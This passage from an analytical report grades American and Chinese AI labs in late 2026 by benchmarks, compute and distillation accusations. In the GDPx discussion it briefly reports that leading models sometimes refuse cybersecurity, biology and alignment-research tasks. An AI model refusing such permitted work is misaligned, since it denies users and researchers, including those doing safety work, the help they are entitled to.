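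The follower still needs chips and engineers to pre-train a model good enough to learn from the teacher's answers. That model may also miss abilities that the teacher doesn't show on the tasks the follower gives it. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model better than the teacher, but the follower can train its model further with its own reinforcement learning.

### The accusations and the replies

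In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. It counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, in addition to the MiniMax exchanges mentioned above. The White House also accused Moonshot in a statement.

The most sweeping accusation came on September 8, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own science and technology.

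Anthropic can see records that outsiders can't, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Even if its numbers are right, they don't show that distillation produced most of the Chinese models' ability. If each exchange averaged 3,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the tens of trillions that developers usually use for pre-training. Those tokens could matter far more in post-training, where developers use much less data and good examples of long tasks are expensive to produce. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small collection even for post-training, though Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models.

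The agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost as $5.6 million. By the arithmetic above, that figure fits the size of V3's final run, and distillation wouldn't change it. But if DeepSeek did learn from American models, a lab without access to them would have to spend more on research to get the same result.

Some analysts attribute much of the progress to efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group points to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In basic attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs, which were short of chips, found ways to cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold, while American labs at first just used more compute.

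Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* supports part of this account. It shows that 69 of the model's 93 attention layers use a method whose computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. However, American labs have made similar savings. Epoch AI reported in September that the time Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 take to start answering also grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for two versions of GPT-5.6 it grows with the square of the length. Efficient attention therefore helps to explain how Chinese labs cope with fewer chips, but it doesn't give them an advantage over every American lab.

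More pre-training is another possible reason. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the models in Moonshot's K2 series. A larger model can learn more from the same data, and the lab must pay for that training whether or not it later distils another model.

These explanations are compatible, because a lab could pre-train a large, efficient model itself and then use a competitor's answers to improve it. The best test would be whether the lag grows when American labs make distillation harder. Ahmed counts a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs, but export controls are another, so their effects would be hard to separate.

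### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release its weights by July 27. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) calls it the largest open-source model ever released. The model has 896 specialised parts, called experts. Each token passes through 16 of them, plus two more that all tokens share.

Moonshot's own benchmarks consistently placed K3 among the top three models, and the voting site Arena.AI ranked it first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gordon writes that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027.

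Investors reacted at once. Asian markets fell, and an index of American chip companies fell 1.6%. Gordon reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value and briefly stopped being the world's most valuable company. The loss resembles the one after DeepSeek's releases in January 2025, when investors also worried that heavy spending on chips might not protect the American lead. Shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai fell 40% in two days.

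The independent results were good but uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model a score of 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, so by this measure Kimi K3 was just under three months behind it.

Artificial Analysis also ran K3 on AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of input files. All of its data is private, so K3 can't have memorised the answers. K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,501. If the ratings work like those in chess, Fable 5's 31-point lead means its work would beat K3's in about 54% of direct comparisons. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 816.

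Price per token is a poor guide to what a model costs to use. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, against $50 for Fable 5. But K3 cost $10.57 on average per AA-Briefcase task, more than Opus 4.8. It wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, which cost only $1.80. Nearly all the rest must have been spent on input, because the agent processes its earlier work again at each of its 83 steps. K3 was also slow, taking 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

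Its results in hacking were much weaker. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models averaged 76% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). These models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

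UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers can get.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a lab training on their answers would have few good ones to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on hacking than on office work.

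The gap in hacking soon narrowed. On October 23 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further post-training. Franzen reports that it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for K3, and 95% on a test of complete cyberattacks, up from 58%. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, up from 44, which put it fourth overall. Gains in scientific reasoning were small, at two points on a physics test. Moonshot also cut its prices by a third, to $10 per million output tokens.

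In early December, K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 index points, according to EconoTimes. That gap was about as large as Moonshot's gain since K3.

The case is strong evidence that Moonshot can train a model only months behind the best and improve it quickly. K3 wasn't Moonshot's only success, since CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model up to that time.

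It remains unclear how much of the work on K3 was Moonshot's own. A description of the model published by NVIDIA lists the size of its training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. Without the number of training tokens, outsiders can't calculate the compute or the cost of the run. Moonshot has also been accused of using restricted chips abroad, so its hardware is uncertain too. The later gains came from post-training. Another model's answers help most at that stage, but a lab's own reinforcement learning can also produce large improvements. Test scores can't separate the two, so they don't show how quickly Moonshot could have built K3 without access to an American model.

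## The American labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading American labs in December 2026. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are near-frontier labs, while Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are model builders. Three well-funded start-ups have too little track record to grade. The hardest labs to classify are Google DeepMind, which one independent ranking places well behind the other two leaders, and SpaceXAI, which was level with OpenAI in August.

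### The three leaders

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its latest main model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on the firm's Intelligence Index, with 65 points. It is also the most expensive of the 74 to run, at $26.54 per task, and each task takes it an average of 44 minutes.

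OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and became widely known when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Its latest main model, GPT-6.2 Astra, entered the Intelligence Index in second place in mid-November with about 62 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports strong results in science and robotics but no improvement on its index of programming agents.

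Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging its two main AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the same index. On November 18 Google added Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Neon scored 61 at a high reasoning setting and ranked third overall, according to AiSeek's Japanese summary of the announcement, *Google、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 xhigh設定で総合3位* (2026).

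Google has quickly narrowed the gap on that index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google's best model had 50. By mid-November, Google's Carbon had 60 points, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 but behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google does less well on a second independent test. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Carbon fifth and Neon sixth, behind four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

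| Model | Intelligence Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61, as Google reports | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 12% |

A different lab comes first on each test, but the difference on GDPx is small. If each task counts as passed or failed, a score near 15% on 206 tasks typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. Chance could therefore explain Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable, but it is much less likely to explain Astra's 8.4-point lead over Carbon.

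Safety filters also affect the GDPx scores. Fable and Astra sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and get no credit for those tasks. Kan and colleagues think this is probably why Neon came first in biology. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would score higher if they refused fewer tasks, so the test may understate Google's lag.

Kan and colleagues conclude that Gemini is still decisively behind in almost every field they tested. They admit that their firm was wrong to predict Gemini's demise earlier in the year, and see faster progress at Google DeepMind in recent months. The Intelligence Index is broader, giving equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Private questions or answers make up 60% of it. The index supports counting Google DeepMind as a leader, though with less confidence than for the other two labs.

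A model can rank high and still be unable to do a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November trial in which the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. None met the standard the institute sets for employees, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index. This report grades labs against one another, so the grades don't depend on whether any model passes such a test.

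### Rented chips and Google's own chips

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips. OpenAI at first relied on Microsoft, but it now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. In April 2026 it expanded both contracts by several gigawatts and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and in May it added SpaceX.

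Some of these suppliers compete with their customers. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026) lists Anthropic's five-year leases, arranged through Broadcom, for about $161 billion of Google's TPU chips, and its commitments of about $115 billion to Google Cloud. Together they made up roughly a third of the $800 billion in compute commitments Anthropic had disclosed by late October. Google earns money from these contracts, but it could have given the same chips to its own lab.

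Google DeepMind uses its parent's chips, called TPUs, so it does not have to find a supplier or persuade lenders before each expansion. It shares the chips with the rest of Google and Google's cloud customers. The fleet is still growing. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. But Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX since October, which suggests that it can't build data centres as fast as it needs them.

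Anthropic and OpenAI can count as leaders even though they rent their compute. Both rent from several suppliers, so neither would lose all its compute if one withdrew. Their main weakness is that they must keep paying for it without a parent company's other income to fall back on.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta set up its current lab in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the lab's first model on April 8, 2026. Muse Wonder and the larger Muse Wonder Full followed six months later. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models. Meta trained them at Prometheus, its own gigawatt-scale data centre. It has also signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

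Meta claims the best results available on several tests of agents, memory and programming, but the independent evidence is more modest. In Artificial Analysis' October index, Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on GDP.pdf, one of nine tests, by completing 33% of the tasks in full. That test accounts for only 5% of the index. The model's overall score can't have been above 50, the score of the sixth-placed model, so it was at least eight points behind Opus 5.5.

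No one has converted that gap into months. Meta is probably well under a year behind, because a model that far behind would be unlikely to beat every current competitor on even one demanding test, as Meta's did. However, Meta might have trained the model especially for that kind of task, so a single first place is limited evidence.

Meta also tested how well its models handle tasks unlike those it had targeted in post-training. It ran Muse Wonder Full and the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort and, for each level, plotted the score on targeted kinds of task against the score on untargeted ones. Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the untargeted tasks than expected from Spark's trend. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. If that is right, Meta has improved its pre-training as well as its performance on particular benchmarks. But Meta chose both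 groups of tasks, so outsiders would have to repeat the comparison with their own tasks to confirm it.

Meta is also competitive in small models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember on November 9, and Artificial Analysis gave it 36 points, matching Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. A week later, Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no other model beat on both score and cost. Muse Ember shows that Meta's engineers can get good results from limited compute, but not that Meta can match a model with 65 points.

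Meta Superintelligence Labs is a near-frontier lab. It has compute on the leaders' scale, money from advertising and models that improved considerably in six months, but it still lacks a model at the top of a broad independent ranking.

### SpaceXAI's models

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company became SpaceXAI after joining SpaceX. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62) scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) notes that Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, which was about a month old, and 23 points higher than Grok 4.3.

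Grok 4.6 was also efficient. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, it scored 1,577 and took about 53 steps per task, compared with about 103 for Opus 5. It also processed about a quarter as much input as Opus 5. An assessment in August would have put SpaceXAI among the leaders.

The leaders then moved ahead, and by late October Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1,812 points. If its score is comparable with Grok 4.6's and the ratings work as in chess, its work would beat Grok 4.6's in about 79% of direct comparisons. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.7 wasn't among the top six models in the October ranking, so if Artificial Analysis had tested it by then, it had at most 50 points.

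Grok 4.8 is late. On November 10, Musk said it had finished pre-training and entered reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) gives one reason for the delay: engineers had replaced JAX and SGLang with their own code in C and C++. JAX is a Google programming library that many labs use for training, and SGLang is an open-source program for running models. At the end of November, the consultancy Big Hat Group's blog *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in testing, with no benchmark results or release date.

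Musk does not expect Grok 4.8 to put the lab back on top. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that he considers Grok 4.8 weaker than Claude Opus 5.5 and thinks Grok 5 should overtake that model in perhaps two or three months. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, so it is most of a year late. When it appears, it will also have to compete with Fable 5.2 and whatever follows.

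Musk said in April that SpaceX was training seven models at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He hasn't said which will become Grok 5. The 6-trillion-parameter model would be twice the size of the models behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. Parameter counts alone aren't enough to work out how much compute the runs need, but they do show that SpaceXAI is still attempting very large ones.

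The software rewrite took about six to eight months, according to 凤凰网, and involved engineers who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket. It may make later models cheaper and faster to train, but it has delayed new models even though the lab has plenty of chips.

### SpaceX's rental business

SpaceX rents computing capacity to two of SpaceXAI's strongest competitors, Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI describes the shift to renting out capacity as an overhaul of SpaceX's business model.

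Anthropic appears to be paying a high rent. 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filings, reports that Anthropic's contract covers about 325,000 chips. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, so if the figure covers both sites, the other 95,000 are in Colossus 2. If those 95,000 are GB200s, Anthropic is renting the equivalent of about 520,000 H100s. Its rent of $15 billion a year then comes to about $3.30 an hour per H100-equivalent. That is well above the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a training run, and it supports Epoch AI's suspicion that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

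The contracts could be a sign that SpaceX has given up on the frontier. If it expected its own lab to win, it might keep its chips, since it can't easily reclaim capacity promised to a competitor when it wants to train the next Grok. Shareholders may also prefer renting out chips to training more models if customers will pay more for the chips than Grok can earn with them.

The compute left for SpaceXAI suggests otherwise. In the middle of 2026 the lab still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a figure that excludes Colossus 1 but probably includes most of Colossus 2. If Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 and the 110,000 chips that Google rents are all GB200s, they would reduce this by about 510,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI would then have roughly 600,000, about as much as at the end of 2025. This doesn't count anything SpaceX has installed since the summer, and it was still expanding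 Colossus 2.

Google also supplies Anthropic, on a larger scale, while keeping its own lab near the top. A lab can therefore rent out data centres and still compete, as long as it keeps enough chips for large training runs and keeps using them for that purpose. Rental income can help, since it pays for new buildings while Grok earns less than Claude or ChatGPT. SpaceXAI would stop counting as a competitor if it cancelled its large training runs, or if it rented out so much of Colossus 2 that it could no longer do them.

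xAI is a near-frontier lab for now. It was able to match OpenAI a few months ago with Grok 4.6, and it still has the means to train a successor.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could afford almost any training run, and other labs also depend on them for theirs. Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia makes many of those chips. Each of the three has trained its own models, but none had the top model on any of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October index. The evidence about their models is older than the evidence about the five labs above.

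Microsoft relied on OpenAI for years, and until October 2025 its contract stopped it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. The team it hired from Inflection became the core of its effort to build its own models. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, which entered a leading leaderboard based on user votes in 13th place. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that many chips would take about three weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than seven months to reach the American threshold of 10^26, so the run was probably closer to the European one.

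Microsoft has no general-purpose model within a year of the best on independent tests. It needs one less than most companies do, because its agreement with OpenAI gives it rights to that lab's models until 2032. The agreement also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Microsoft can't train a frontier model or hasn't yet tried very hard.

Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024 and a second generation a year later. It designs its own chips, but Anthropic uses a large share of them, and Amazon's cloud customers can buy Claude as easily as Nova. Like Microsoft, Amazon has no model near the top of the broad rankings. Epoch AI knows little about how much compute either company gives its own researchers, but thinks the amounts could be large, given the size of both companies.

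Nvidia trains the Nemotron models and publishes their weights, along with much of the data and many of the methods. Several of its earlier Nemotron models were altered versions of Meta's Llama, so they demonstrated Nvidia's skill in post-training more than its ability to pre-train at the largest scale. In December 2025 it introduced Nemotron 3, starting with a small model of about 30 billion parameters, and said larger ones would follow in 2026. Nvidia gains when more companies build on open models, even if its own are not the best, because those companies need chips to run them.

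In October, Artificial Analysis found that the best models with published weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so any that Artificial Analysis had tested by then scored no more than 32. The leading model scored 58, and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36.

Google and Meta have shown that large companies that did not start in AI can reach or approach the frontier. This seems to take considerable effort, since Meta rebuilt its lab from the ground up and spent more than a year on it before releasing Muse Wonder. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also build models, but none of them has produced a comparable result, so they do not yet count as frontier labs.

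### Start-ups without a frontier model

Some American start-ups have raised billions of dollars because of who founded them. Three of the best funded are Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross has since left for Meta. The company rents Google's TPUs and had raised about $3 billion by the end of 2025. Sutskever has said that it intends to release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. It had released no model by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not judge its research.

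Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, started Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models from other labs, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Offering this service requires expertise in post-training and in running large clusters, but it doesn't show that the company can pre-train a frontier model. Several founders had left by January 2026, including Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who went to OpenAI.

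Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024 and first worked on programming agents. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion, with Nvidia as the main investor, to build an American alternative to DeepSeek's open-weight models. It planned its first large release for 2026. A year after the funding round, Chinese models held first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight models, so any Reflection model it had tested ranked no higher.

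At the $1 billion to $3 billion a year estimated earlier for a follower, $2 billion would last eight months to two years. It would cover only about five weeks of a leader's research compute. These companies therefore need either much more capital or a method that uses far less compute than the leaders' methods. Their founders have the experience to look for such a method, but reputation is not enough to grade a company on, so none of the three can be graded until it releases a large model of its own.

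### The grades

The table lists the model that counted most towards each grade. The evidence for the last six companies is from 2025 or early 2026, so some of them may have newer models.

| Lab | Grade | Model | Source of compute | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | leader | Claude Fable 5.2 | rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | leader | GPT-6.2 Astra | rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | November 2026 |
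| Google DeepMind | leader, in doubt | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | mostly Google's own chips | November 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | near-frontier | Muse Wonder Full | Meta's own data centres and rented chips | October 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | near-frontier, in doubt | Grok 4.6; Grok 4.7 is newer | SpaceX's own data centres | August to December 2026 |
| Microsoft | model builder | MAI-1-preview | its own data centres | August 2025 |
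| Amazon | model builder | Nova 2 | its own data centres | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | model builder | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia chips | December 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | none yet | none released | rents from Google | end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | none yet | none of its own | rented chips | January 2026 |
| Reflection AI | none yet | none of frontier size | rented chips | October 2025 |

Google DeepMind would drop to near-frontier if its next main model also scored well behind the leaders on tests like GDPx and fell well behind on the Intelligence Index too. A Gemini model that ranked first or second on both would confirm that Google DeepMind is a frontier lab.

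SpaceXAI's grade depends mostly on Grok 5. If independent testers rank it alongside the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, SpaceXAI will be a leader again. If SpaceXAI still has nothing better than Grok 4.6 in August 2027, its best model will be a year behind, and the lab will become a model builder despite its chips.

Microsoft's and Amazon's placements could already be out of date, because either company could have trained a much larger model since the date of the evidence in the table. Either would move up if an independent score placed it within a year of the leaders, as both clearly have the means to continue. A start-up with such a score would also have to show that it could pay for its next model.

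## The Chinese labs

No Chinese lab is a leader in December 2026. Alibaba and Moonshot are near-frontier labs, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and ByteDance probably are too. Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, Meituan, Xiaomi, Huawei, StepFun, iFlytek and SenseTime are model builders.

A lab's lag keeps growing until it releases a better model. To be less than a year behind in December 2026, a lab needs a model at least as good as the leaders' best of December 2025, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot reached that level in April with Kimi K2.6. Other Chinese labs are harder to place because the only scores for many of their models are the labs' own. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about six months closer to the leaders than CAISI's tests did, and an error that large could change whether a lab counts as less than a year behind.

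### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, set up its Seed lab in 2023. Seed builds the models for Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and for ByteDance's cloud business. In February 2026 it released the Seed 2.0 language models and kept their weights private. In ByteDance's own benchmark results, the strongest, Seed 2.0 Pro, was roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If those results are right, Seed 2.0 Pro is now about a year behind the frontier, and ByteDance's grade depends on whether it has since trained something better.

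ByteDance certainly has the means, with its own data centres and Nvidia chips that it rents in Southeast Asia and Norway. One of the job adverts that Wu and colleagues collected was for an engineer to speed up Seed's main inference software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, so ByteDance still serves at least some of its users with Nvidia chips.

ByteDance also seems to want much larger models. Huxiu reported in August that its senior managers had said internally that the company does not distil and that they intended to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Several large Chinese models activate about 3% of their parameters for each token. At that share, a model with 10 trillion parameters would activate 300 billion, and pre-training it on 35 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is several times what V4-Pro probably needed, but below the American legal threshold.

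ByteDance's clearest success is in video. 凤凰网's *中国模型集体出击，美媒：美国同行面临“死亡地带”* (2026) reports that Seedance 2.5, released at the end of July, can generate 30 seconds of video at a time, twice as much as its predecessor. Video doesn't count towards the grade, so ByteDance's near-frontier grade is uncertain.

Alibaba began in online shopping and now also runs a large cloud business, which sells access to its Qwen models. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, names it as one of the first Chinese developers to release a model with more than a trillion parameters, Qwen-3-Max-Preview, in September 2025. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, followed in August 2026, and Qwen4-Max on November 16.

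Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, but Alibaba redesigned the network and cut the active parameters from 95 billion to 71 billion. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that the new model also uses 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's internal office-work test. Together, these changes would reduce the computation per task by 43% to 51%, not counting attention. The average price per task fell further, by 62%, partly because Alibaba also cut its prices.

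Alibaba's charts don't show that it has caught the leaders. Qwen4-Max came first on four of Alibaba's 16 published benchmarks, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives two of the programming results. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, just ahead of Opus 5.5 with 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim to beat K3.1 Pro at coding, which is true on some tests but not on others.

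Qwen4-Max's scores on hacking tests may understate its general ability, because Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills. The company kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private and plans to release only smaller Qwen4 models openly. Its earlier Max models were also private, except for Qwen3.8-Max. Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's own services, at $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro.

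Independent evidence supports grading Alibaba as near-frontier. In April, its Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored slightly below Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba has released two much larger models since then. It trains them in its own data centres and on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and its other businesses can pay for the next model.

### Tencent and Baidu

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business, has as much money for AI as almost any company in China but a weaker record in language models. Its HY 2.0 model, from December 2025, had 406 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. That month Tencent also made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. It trains its models in its own data centres and has access to Blackwell chips in Japan.

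A Tencent model was among the ten most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-July 2026, according to Gordon. But xyzlabs, in the newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, says some models rank highly there because they are free or heavily subsidised, including Tencent's. Like Microsoft, Tencent can do without a frontier model of its own. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, has offered DeepSeek's models alongside Tencent's since early 2025. Tencent is a model builder, but one good independent score would be enough to move it to a higher category.

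Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and was the first large Chinese company to release a rival to ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. ERNIE 5.0, released in January 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, so the news site ifeng (凤凰网) was wrong to call Qwen3.8-Max only the second Chinese model above 2 trillion. Baidu designs its own Kunlun chips and announced a cluster of 30,000 of them in April 2025, but it still relies mainly on Nvidia. Developers now use competitors' models more widely than Baidu's, and no independent result places Baidu within a year of the leaders, so it counts as a model builder.

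### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no large business outside AI, and each has used its limited compute differently. Huxiu describes Moonshot as betting on larger pre-training runs, Z.ai on more post-training, and DeepSeek on getting more out of its hardware.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money and chips from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. The lab still makes little effort to sell, and Wu and colleagues found only one sales job among its 47 job adverts. It competes on price. In July it charged about $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, less than 2% of Anthropic's price for Fable. At the end of that month it released the finished version of V4-Flash, a smaller model, and in September the improved V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek claims that V4-Flash scored far higher than the preview of V4-Pro on tests of agents (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek,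 MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). A small model overtaking a large one within three months is a sign of fast progress in post-training.

DeepSeek has mainly used Nvidia chips for training. According to Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to serve V4-Pro to users. DeepSeek is now building its own data centres, and Wu and colleagues found a job advert for one in Inner Mongolia. It is also trying to develop its own chips, according to Huxiu.

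Yang Zhilin, a graduate of Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot in 2023. Its latest model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. It earns money from subscriptions to its Kimi assistant and from developers who pay to use its models. Its users include American companies. The programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler programming work. Moonshot rents compute from cloud companies and, according to its job adverts, plans to combine this with its own data centres.

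Moonshot had first tried to catch up by letting its models reason for longer. According to Huxiu's summary of the K3 technical report, the team concluded that the quick gains from this had hidden a lack of pre-training, which was an important reason why the gap with the leaders had widened. Moonshot corrected this in K3 with a much larger base model. This is useful evidence about what a follower needs, because Moonshot had tried both approaches on its own models.

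Moonshot's grade is the most certain of any Chinese lab's. Its K3.1 Pro matched a June model from Anthropic on hacking, and in October it was only three points behind the best model on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened that gap to about ten points, so Moonshot isn't a leader.

Researchers at Tsinghua founded Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in 2019. In 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing and running models on customers' own computers. Its job adverts list government bodies and state-owned energy and finance companies as target customers. It earned only 9.8% of its revenue abroad, but it has begun selling to foreign governments that want control over the AI they use. It announced its GLM-5.2 model in June, days after American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's best models.

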